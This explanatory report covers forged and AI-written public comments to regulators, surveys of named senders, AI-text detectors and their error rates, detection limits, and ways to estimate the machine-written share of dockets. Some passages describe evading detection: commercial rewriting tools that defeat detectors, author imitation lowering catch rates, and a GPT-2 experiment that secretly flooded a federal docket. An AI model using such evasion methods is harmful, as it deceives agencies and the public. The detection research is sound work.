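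Sending out more emails does not solve this. With 13,244 people contacted and 385 replies, the true share could be anywhere from 1.7% to 98.8%, depending on what the people who did not reply would have said, even though the interval in the table looks reasonably narrow. Picking 100 names and trying them by phone, by letter and if necessary at the door until 80 had answered would be much better. If 48 of the 80 denied their comments, the share among the 100 would have to lie between 48% and 68%, whatever the other 20 would have said. Sampling error would widen that range by about ten points each way, but the result would still be far more informative. Nastri told his board in March 2026, in general terms, that the district was considering a more "aggressive" way of checking.

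People who do answer can also be wrong. Someone who clicked through a petition page months ago may not remember it. If 5% of genuine senders forget, 5% of answers will be denials even when a docket contains no forgeries. An agency could measure this by also asking some people whose participation it can confirm, such as those who spoke at the hearing, and counting how many deny having written.

The Wall Street Journal ran a well-known check of this kind in 2017. It emailed people whose addresses appeared on comments to federal agencies, and 72% of those who answered about a much-repeated net neutrality comment said they had nothing to do with it. Like the South Coast check, the survey was weakened by its reliance on whoever chose to reply. But the New York investigation later confirmed widespread forgery in the net neutrality docket, as the denials had suggested.

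### The Bay Area, North Carolina and Ohio

The San Francisco Bay Area's regional air district received emails asking it to study the costs to homeowners before carrying out a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. At least 85 of the emails came through Speak4, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI, on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. The San Francisco Chronicle contacted people named as senders and confirmed that at least ten had never agreed to the emails. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*.

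Ten denials are good evidence that something went wrong, and better evidence than the South Coast's three. They don't give a rate without the number of people who confirmed their emails. If all ten were among the 85 known emails, at least 12% of those were false, and the true figure could be much higher. The batch is small enough that a couple of staff could try to contact all 85 people in a week, so there is no need to draw a sample.

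Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, used lobbying disclosures to find that Chevron had given the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council's spokesman defended its opposition to mandates but did not say what the money was for. The payment alone does not show who funded the emails the Chronicle examined, because the Chronicle had published its findings before that quarter began.

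In July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, began receiving near-identical emails in favour of extending the Transco gas pipeline. One commissioner, Dan Besse, put the total at 1,000 to 1,500. Cities and counties have little say over such pipelines, but supporters and opponents both want their backing to show to federal regulators. Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports that when Besse and the board's chair, Don Martin, wrote back to some of the people named as senders, those constituents said they had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

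Replying to the address on an email is a poor way to sample the people named, and it isn't an independent way to reach them. But both commissioners were used to mass emails, in which people sign up to send a ready-made letter, so they could compare the answers with those from earlier campaigns. Martin told Carolina Political Review (*A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired*, 2025) that no one in those campaigns had ever written back to deny sending an email. This time, the only replies Besse could recall were denials. Forgetfulness ought to affect every campaign to some degree, so it is not a very convincing explanation for a sudden run of denials in this one.

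Williams, the pipeline's owner, nonetheless offered that explanation. A company representative said that a person might forget having submitted a letter, and that residents had sent the emails themselves from a web page where they could check the draft. Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, gave the commissioners a different account, saying the company had asked "groups" that support natural gas to contact them. When Besse asked whether the senders had agreed to this particular message, Atchie replied that they opted in on "a holistic basis of energy infrastructure".

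The emails had gone out through CiviClick. Clevinger told Soraghan that a third party, which he would not name, had used the platform on behalf of Williams. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone," he said. "We're a conduit." That is hard to reconcile with the Campaigns & Elections interview, published about a month earlier, in which he described his firm's "grueling work" on the South Coast campaign and its outreach to its own database. In Forsyth County, the emails stopped on the day Martin complained to Williams. They did not persuade the board, which later voted unanimously to raise safety and environmental objections to the pipeline.

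In Ohio, investigators looked people up instead of asking them. Open Road Renewables wanted to build Crossroads, a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County. Before a hearing in January 2026, Doug Herling, a vice president of the company, reviewed the comments filed with the Ohio Power Siting Board, which approves energy projects. *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Herling found at least 34 from people who had apparently given a false name or lied about living in the county. Dozens of other opponents had commented anonymously. The news site Canary Media then searched for the suspect names in online voter and address records. It could confirm only one, and an email to that person bounced, according to Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project*.

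A records search doesn't depend on people replying, and it can expose invented names, which a survey would record only as non-replies. But commercial address records are patchy, and a real resident may be unregistered to vote, new to the county or listed under another surname. One missing name therefore proves little, but 33 out of 34 is more than bad records would normally produce. Herling had an interest in the result, although the journalists' search supported him. He had also picked the 34 names because they looked false, so the result can't be extended to the remaining comments. Even a match would not have shown that the person wrote the comment, since forgers can copy real names from the same records. One local opponent could have made up 34 names in an evening, and the published evidence does not point to AI or to a campaign firm.

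Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* reports that the siting board refused the permit in March 2026, citing local opposition. By August the state's regulators had still done little about unauthorised comments, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

### Requests for a criminal investigation

A survey can establish that names are false without revealing who used them. The forger might be the campaign firm, a subcontractor paid per name, or an opponent who wanted to discredit the campaign. The best evidence would be the platform's records of when each person agreed, on which web page and from what network address. Williams suggested that CiviClick could supply contact details for the sender of every pipeline email, but Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked about this. Firms can make such records up, as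 several did in the net neutrality case, so someone would have to check them with the people they name. A prosecutor can often demand these records from a private company, but an air district's survey team cannot.

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate the South Coast emails, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). In March, 22 state and local elected officials asked Bonta and four district attorneys for a similar investigation that would also cover the Bay Area. Neither Bonta nor Hochman had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote her article that spring. Planning Magazine's June account mentions the calls for an investigation but no response from prosecutors.

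The Sierra Club's announcement of the March letter refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments". Neither the district's survey nor the calls made by the Sierra Club's own campaigner can support that description.

### What a yes or a no leaves open

The three denials and two confirmations at the South Coast district would look the same whether AI wrote all the emails or none of them. People who deny sending an email don't know what produced it, and people who confirm one may have written every word, had help from a chatbot, or approved a draft that the platform's AI composed from three answers.

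Consent also comes in degrees, which a single yes-or-no question can't capture. One person reads a draft and presses "send". Another agrees to a position and leaves the wording to the organiser. A third ticked a box about affordable energy two years ago, which may be all that Atchie's "holistic" opt-in involved. If an agency asks "Did you write this?", the second person will truthfully say no, and the email will look forged. If it asks "Did you agree to support this campaign?", the third may say yes without having heard of the pipeline. The South Coast team asked about both writing and authorising, so the three denials it received don't just mean that someone else wrote the text. A fuller survey would ask separately whether the person had seen the text, whether they knew which agency would get it, and whether any personal story in it was true.

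Even a person who read the email and chose to send it may have misunderstood the rule. Some opponents of the South Coast rules called them a mandate, although residents could still have bought gas heaters. In the sponsored interview, Klink first said that people replacing their equipment "wouldn't have been able to buy a natural gas replacement", then added that they could if they paid a tax. A homeowner who heard only the first half might well have sent an angry email, and would have confirmed sending it when the district got in touch.

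## Judging whether a single text was machine-written

The people named on a comment can say whether they sent it, but they often cannot say what produced the wording, so an agency can examine the text itself. An AI detector is a program that estimates from a text whether a language model wrote it. It does not need a reply from the sender or server logs. Checking 20,000 comments of about 80 words each would cost between $77 and $192 at the prices that *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) recorded for three commercial detectors.

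Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing.

### Measuring predictability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To score a comment, the detector runs it through a model and notes the probability of each token that actually came next. Models mostly write tokens that models consider likely, while people more often choose something unexpected. The average surprise is called log-perplexity:

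log PPL = −(1/*L*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L)

Here *L* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to token *i*. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the score is 0.92. Replacing the middle token with one that has a probability of 0.01 raises the score to 2.00. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

The weakness of this method is that the detector does not have the user's prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, 2024) call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was unsurprising given that request, but a detector given only the answer rated it more surprising than most human writing.

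The Binoculars detector corrects for odd subjects by using two closely related models. It computes the log-perplexity of the text as above, then the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are given the other's at each point in the text. The score is the first number divided by the second. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. A person's odd choice of words raises mainly the first, so the ratio goes up. Human text scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine-made. The capybara passage scored 0.73.

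In tests by its developers, Hans and colleagues, Binoculars detected over 90% of texts from ChatGPT and other models with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. But it measures whether a model could easily have produced a text, so it can also flag famous human texts that models have memorised. It flagged three of the 11 that the researchers tried, including the US Constitution. A citizen who pastes a well-known passage of law into a comment could also be flagged.

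### Training a classifier

To build a classifier, a developer collects many texts of known origin and labels each one human or machine. A program, usually a small language model, processes them and adjusts its internal settings until its scores separate the two groups. It then gives each new text a score, typically between 0 and 1, and flags those above a threshold. The developer doesn't specify which features to use, so the program may rely on word choice, sentence rhythm or any accidental difference between the two groups.

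Detectors can learn to rely on incidental features of their training data, such as text length. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained detectors for Kazakh and found that one had partly learned to treat short texts as machine-made. It wrongly flagged 26.9% of human passages cut to 50 words. Adding short human and machine-made excerpts to the training data reduced this to 13.2%, and setting a threshold for that length brought it down to 1.3%, although the detector then caught only 67.3% of the machine-made excerpts.

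Pangram and Originality.ai, two commercial detectors, are trained classifiers. GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across the text, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Pangram's developer also finds human texts that the classifier gets wrong and retrains it on them, a method called "hard-negative mining". Classifiers can become obsolete. Jabarian and Imas tested a free classifier that its developers had trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 95% of human passages as AI.

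### Error rates in recent tests

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. The table gives some of their results for two detectors. "Missed" is the worst result among the four models.

| Text | Average length | Pangram: human texts flagged | Pangram: AI texts missed | GPTZero: human texts flagged | GPTZero: AI texts missed |
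|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short Amazon reviews | Under 50 words | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 13.4% |
| All Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The reviews are probably the closest match to an ordinary public comment. These figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because for the full-length texts the researchers chose the threshold that worked best for each detector and genre, which an agency can't do with comments of unknown origin. When Jabarian and Imas applied a threshold of 0.5 to everything, Pangram flagged no human text and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of AI text, depending on which model wrote it. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human text but missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4.

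Epoch AI ran a newer test with the detector versions available in June 2026. The human-written sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. When Epoch gave three leading AI models a simple request, each detector missed at most two of the 297 resulting passages. When it asked the models to imitate a particular author, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the three detectors missed between 24% and 29%, which matters for rulemaking because one technical submission may carry more weight than a thousand short letters.

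Rewriting also makes machine-made text harder to detect. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through a commercial tool advertised for this purpose. Afterwards, GPTZero missed more than half of the passages in most categories, and Originality.ai missed up to 21%. Pangram never missed more than 5%. Such figures date quickly because the makers of detectors and rewriting tools respond to each other. An agency that runs a detector and gets few flags therefore cannot conclude that people wrote the comments.

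Much less is known about comments that a person and a chatbot wrote together. Jabarian and Imas, like Epoch AI, used only texts that were wholly human or wholly machine-made before any rewriting. Pangram and GPTZero can return a verdict of "mixed", but it seems less reliable than their "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT came out. Few of these essays were labelled "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as AI use raised Pangram's false-positive rate sharply, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when low-confidence labels were also counted. An agency that treats "mixed" as "AI" would lose much of the accuracy that these products advertise.

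### Short comments

Predictability scores are averages, and an average over a few tokens is unstable. One strange word hardly matters in a long letter but can decide the score of a single sentence. A threshold that suits long texts can therefore misfire on short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out by how much. If a threshold has a false-positive rate of α at a length of *n*₀ tokens, then at length *n* the rate is

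1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*₀)),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the human average at the original length, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a false-positive rate of 1%, *z* is 2.33. In a text a quarter as long, the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations from the average, and the false-positive rate rises to about 12%.

The formula assumes that the human average stays the same at every length, which is true of Binoculars but not of simpler scores. Janga and Zhan tested Binoculars on encyclopedia entries, news and product reviews, and on text from two small, open AI models. They first set a single threshold for 200-token texts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, then set a separate threshold for each length.

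| Length | False-positive rate with the 200-token threshold | Detection rate with a threshold for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens (about 8 words) | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 tokens (about 38 words) | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 tokens (about 75 words) | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Separate thresholds kept false positives near 5% on average but left most short machine-made texts undetected. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector give no verdict at lengths where it catches too few machine-made texts to be useful. That seems right for public comments, many of which are only a sentence or two. Pangram did much better on short reviews, but Jabarian and Imas had only about 160 human passages under 50 words across all genres.

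### Non-native writers

Some early detectors were unfair to people writing in a second language. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested commercial detectors on essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to Hans and colleagues, the detectors wrongly marked 48% to 76% of the essays as machine-written. This is probably because people with a smaller vocabulary use more common words and simpler sentences, which a language model can predict more easily.

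Later tests show that detectors need not have this bias. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from a website for people learning academic English. It classified 99.67% of them correctly, both in their original form and with the grammar corrected.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a much larger collection of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with a professionally edited version. The study ran 13 free detectors at their default settings. On the original manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that ranks how likely each token was. Human editing raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, another predictability detector, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered the share flagged by a classifier called MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%.

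A detector that flags everything probably has a badly chosen default threshold rather than a particular problem with non-native English. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers, so their results do not show how much of each error rate is due to the writers' first language. They also did not test Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai, which agencies would be more likely to buy. Still, the choice of detector clearly matters a great deal. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, got a similar result in its own test. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, some detectors classified every human text correctly and others got every one wrong.

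A detector with a low average false-positive rate can also have a high rate for one group. When Janga and Zhan used a single threshold for all 50-token texts, one simple detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of the encyclopedia entries but only 0.8% of the news. An agency that expects comments from immigrant farmworkers should therefore measure the false-positive rate on writing like theirs.

### What a flag means in a docket of 20,000

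Suppose the South Coast air district had checked its 20,000 emails with a good detector, one that catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The split between correct and false flags would depend on the share of emails that were machine-written, as these two cases show:

| Machine-made emails | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
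| 2,000 (10%) | 1,900 | 180 | 91% |
| 200 (1%) | 190 | 198 | 49% |

In the second case, a flagged email is about as likely to be human-written as machine-written. At that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of flags to be correct. Flags are even less reliable for short comments. At 50 tokens, Binoculars detects 21.6% of machine-written text with a false-positive rate of 5%, so only about a third of its flags would be correct even if 10% of the comments were machine-written.

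Pangram and GPTZero may well achieve a false-positive rate of 0.1% on long texts, but the published tests are too small to prove it. Although neither flagged any of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, their true rates could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about 120 false flags among 19,800 human emails. The uncertainty is even larger because Epoch took five passages from each author, so the passages aren't fully independent.

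An agency could better estimate a detector's false-flag rate using its own archive. Comments received before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are almost certainly free of modern AI text, so nearly every flag on them would be an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 old comments with no false flags. These should be different texts, not copies of one form letter, and should be similar to the new comments in length and subject. The admissions researchers checked their detectors on old essays in the same way.

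The arithmetic also shows that it makes more sense to run a detector on comments that other evidence has made suspicious than on the whole docket. A flag multiplies the odds that a comment is machine-made by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate, which is 95 here. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they become 95 to 99, or about even. But if an email belongs to a batch that arrived in one second from a data centre, and staff already think it equally likely that a machine or a person wrote it, the same flag raises the probability that a machine wrote it to 99%.

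Adding a second detector is of limited help because it will miss many of the machine-written texts that the first one missed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors on texts of known origin and found that machine-written texts that were easy for one to detect tended to be easy for the other. An agency could use its old comments to check whether two detectors also wrongly flag the same human-written texts.

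### Human readers

The first well-known test of whether people can recognise machine-written comments took place on a real federal docket. In October 2019, Idaho was seeking permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, describes training GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in other states, choosing 1,001 of the best results and submitting them automatically over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the government received. After the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency about the generated comments and withdrew them.

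Weiss then paid 108 online workers, who had all passed a short test with more obvious examples, to judge whether a sample of comments from the docket came from a bot. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They labelled 31% of the machine-written comments as the work of a bot, and 33% of the others. Real commenters seem to have aroused suspicion by making spelling mistakes, writing in capitals or leaving "[Insert Comment Here]" at the top of a form letter.

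The result is striking for such a weak model, but the conditions made detection harder. Weiss had discarded about half of the generated comments he read, and the workers spent only 13.5 seconds on each comment they judged. They also had little experience of AI writing in 2019.

People detect AI text much better if they often use AI for writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked readers to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by AI. Four people who did not use AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used it caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Over five rounds, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Only Pangram, an automatic detector, came close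 to that result.

The experts looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and words that AI overuses. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI, and they expected machines to make more grammatical mistakes than people, although machines make fewer.

However, an agency should not rely on one expert. One of the five caught only 17% of articles by a newer model, and another wrongly flagged 23% of human articles in the final round. The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, so the results are weak evidence of how well experts would judge a hurried email from a homeowner. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per text. At that price, five readers would cost $200,000 for 20,000 comments, but only $10 for a single letter that a review panel plans to rely on from an expert it doesn't know. Unlike a detector's score, the readers'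 verdict would come with reasons that the panel could examine and the letter's author could answer.

### The theoretical limit

If AI text became exactly like human text, no detector or reader could tell them apart. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) calculated how good the best possible detector could be as AI text becomes more like human text. They measured this by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

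They measured the difference between machine and human text by total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest value of detection rate minus false-positive rate that any test for sorting texts into "machine" and "human" could achieve. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

It follows that a detector's detection rate can never exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. On a graph with the false-positive rate along the bottom, this ceiling starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The area under it is the highest possible AUROC:

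AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. The ceiling on the detection rate at a given false-positive rate is more informative for an agency, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would produce far too many false accusations. At the same TV, an agency that tolerates a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 21% of machine-made comments.

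The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish how large TV is for real comments. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that TV is hard to estimate, though they offer some evidence that it could shrink as models improve. Detector tests give a rough minimum. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all the plainly prompted AI passages and flagged no human ones, so TV for those texts must have been close to 1. For passages that imitated an author, TV was still around 0.9 or more. So better models have not yet made ordinary chatbot prose undetectable, perhaps because companies train chatbots to write in a consistent, helpful style rather than to reproduce the full range of human writing. Imitation does reduce TV, and the theorem shows that if a model reduced it to zero, no detector could distinguish the model's text from human writing.

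### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single text, and that an investigator may have several from the same source, so small differences can add up. Suppose that a turn of phrase appears in 60% of machine-made comments and 40% of human ones. If nothing else distinguishes them, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. Someone who judges one comment by that phrase will be right 60% of the time. With 25 independent comments, all from one source, they can check whether the phrase appears in at least 13, and will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 comments, this rises to about 98%.

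Chakraborty and colleagues proved that human and machine text can always be told apart with enough samples, as long as the two differ at all. The number needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between them, so halving the distance means collecting about four times as much text. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Longer texts help similarly. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, consider the original impossibility result too pessimistic because it ignores both the length of a text and the chance to collect more samples.

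Whether an agency can use this depends on how much text it has from each author. An account that posts 60 statements in an online deliberation provides plenty, as does a consultant who files long comments on many rules. But most members of the public write once and briefly, and staff cannot ask them for 24 more letters to help judge the first.

Staff could instead pool the emails sent through one campaign platform. This works only if a single source wrote them all. If a chatbot wrote half and supporters typed the rest themselves, the pooled result would describe neither group, and the agency would need a method that estimates the proportion of each. The emails must also be reasonably independent. If a campaign firm generates 1,000 emails from the same instructions, they will share many features, and the thousandth will add much less information than the second. Chakraborty and colleagues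 extended their proof to texts that depend on one another and found that detection then requires more samples.

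## Estimating how much of a whole body of submissions is machine-written

When supporters write some of a campaign's emails and a chatbot writes the rest, staff can often estimate the chatbot's share without knowing which emails it wrote. In a large collection, the supporters' emails that a detector wrongly flags partly offset the chatbot emails it misses, and staff who know how often each error occurs can correct for the remaining error.

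In 2026, Pew Research Center compared two versions of the Pangram detector on a large collection of web pages. The two versions agreed on 96% of the pages, but most pages showed no sign of AI, and the versions would have agreed on most of those anyway. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. If both versions flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5%, and that they agreed on slightly under half of the pages that either one flagged. Their estimates of the overall share of AI text were still reasonably close, but this doesn't prove the estimates right, since two versions of one product may well make the same mistakes.

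### Correcting the share of flags

Let *a* be the base rate, which is now the unknown, with *d* and *f* again standing for the detection and false-positive rates. The detector flags *ad* of the docket correctly and (1 − *a*)*f* wrongly. Setting the sum equal to the flagged share and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 14% of a docket. The estimated machine-written share is (0.14 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 13.6%. In a docket of 10,000 comments, that is about 1,364 machine-written comments. The detector misses 136 of these and wrongly flags 173 human-written comments. These errors nearly cancel, so the raw figure of 14% is close to the estimate. The correction matters more when flags are rare. If the same detector flags 3% of a docket, the estimate is only 1.1%.

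With 10,000 comments, chance would move the 13.6% estimate by less than a percentage point either way. An error in the assumed false-positive or detection rate can shift it much more. If the false-positive rate is actually 5%, the true share is 10.6%, and if the detection rate is actually 60%, it is 20.7%. Collecting more comments does not reduce this kind of error. An agency therefore needs to measure the detection rate on freshly generated comments like those in its docket, and the false-positive rate on comments from its archive.

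### Estimating the share from word frequencies

It is also possible to skip the detector and count words. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They treated the collection as a mixture of two kinds of writing:

*P* = (1 − *a*)*P*_human + *aP*_AI

Here *P*_human and *P*_AI give the probability of any particular sentence in human and AI writing. The method has four steps:

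1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, then give a language model the same papers and reviewing instructions so that it writes a matching set.
2. For every adjective, work out the share of sentences in each set that contain it.
3. Estimate how probable each new sentence is as human writing by multiplying together the human rates for the adjectives it contains and, for every other adjective, one minus the rate. Do the same with the AI rates.
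4. Find the value of *a* that makes the whole new collection most probable, which is the value that maximises the sum of log[(1 − *a*)*P*_human(*x*) + *aP*_AI(*x*)] over all sentences *x*. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

An invented example with one word shows why this works. Suppose "commendable" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 2% of AI sentences and 0.3% of the sentences in a new collection. The best estimate of *a* is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (2 − 0.1), or 10.5%. This is the same correction formula, with the word used as a detector. It is a very poor detector, because 98% of AI sentences don't contain it and about 30% of the sentences in the collection that do are human. That makes it too unreliable for judging a single comment, but in 100,000 sentences the sampling error of the estimate would be less than two percentage points. Using many adjectives reduces the error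 further.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they made from older human reviews and AI-written ones, with AI shares from 0% to 25%. For reviews from three AI conferences, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. The best detector they tried for comparison was off by up to 11.2 points.

### Peer reviews

At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, the estimated share of peer-review sentences written or heavily edited by AI rose from 1.6% just before ChatGPT's release to 10.6% in the 2024 reviews. It rose from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL, two other AI conferences. The true share before ChatGPT was presumably about zero, so the earlier figures roughly indicate the method's error. Reviews for 15 journals in the Nature group showed no significant rise.

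These figures are shares of sentences. According to *Gen-Review* (2025), another team ran the detector GPTZero on the 2024 ICLR reviews and found that AI had potentially helped with 15% of them. This share of reviews is compatible with the shares of sentences, since a reviewer may use AI for only part of a review.

By the 2026 conference, the share was much higher. Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that Pangram's software classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) adds that a further 39% had some AI editing or partly AI-generated text. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but not to write the whole review.

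Pangram sells the detector, but Emi tested it on reviews from 2022. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 lightly AI-edited. With so few false positives, the correction formula would leave the 21% figure unchanged or raise it slightly. Such estimates can seldom be confirmed directly because nobody knows which real reviewers used AI, although another conference, ICML, used hidden instructions to catch several hundred cases in 2026.

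### Consumer complaints

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints from the public about banks, lenders and credit reporting agencies. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the word-frequency method to 687,241 of them. The estimated AI share of the text was 1.5% before ChatGPT, 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. In 2024 it ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, but California and New York were both close to 17%. Some of the variation is probably noise in the smaller states.

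The number of complaints has also soared, from 1,657,600 in 2023 to 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, according to CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The timing does not fit well with AI as the cause. If AI had written all the extra complaints in 2024, they alone would have made up 48% of that year's total, but the estimated AI share was less than half that and had hardly moved in a year. However, the estimate covers only part of 2024 and none of 2025, when the increase was even larger.

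The surge has other explanations. About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting, and the CFPB describes "credit repair and other actors who are misusing the complaint process". Companies sent back about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, though one credit reporting agency accounted for more than 90% of these. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* mentions a scam that spread on TikTok. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* estimates that 43% of all published complaint narratives came from bought or downloaded templates.

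Copied templates are also a problem for the estimate, because the mixture model assumes the texts are independent. If 10,000 people paste in one letter that a chatbot wrote, the method counts it 10,000 times. The resulting estimate would be correct as a share of text but misleading as a measure of how many people used AI. An analyst should group the duplicates first and report the share with and without them.

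Official statements attributing surges to AI cannot replace measurement. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand for government services that officials or other credible sources had linked to AI, including surges in responses to public consultations in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. They say their method supports no causal or quantitative claims, and that some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released.

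### Parliamentary and other official texts

Counting a single phrase is the crudest approach. PoliticsHome found "I rise to speak", supposedly common in ChatGPT's writing, 601 times in UK parliamentary debates in roughly the first eight months of 2025, up from 131 in the same months of 2024. But the count for 2023 was 227, so it fell between 2023 and 2024 while AI use was spreading. The 2024 general election also interrupted Parliament's work that year and brought in hundreds of new members, who may speak more formally.

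Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on older texts and on versions of them that Gemini and GPT models wrote from summaries. They ran it on written statements to the UK Parliament and on motions by members of the Swedish Parliament. They counted the texts classified as AI-written as a whole and, separately, those with at least one paragraph classified as AI-written. The last column below applies the correction formula, using the earliest figure as the false-positive rate and assuming the classifier detects all AI text. If it misses some, the true share is higher.

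| Texts flagged | 2021 (Sweden: 2021–22) | 2026 to April (Sweden: 2025–26) | Corrected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.35% | 15.45% | 13.4% |
| UK, whole text | 0.13% | 2.12% | 2.0% |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 0.99% | 9.43% | 8.5% |
| Sweden, whole text | 0.03% | 6.47% | 6.4% |

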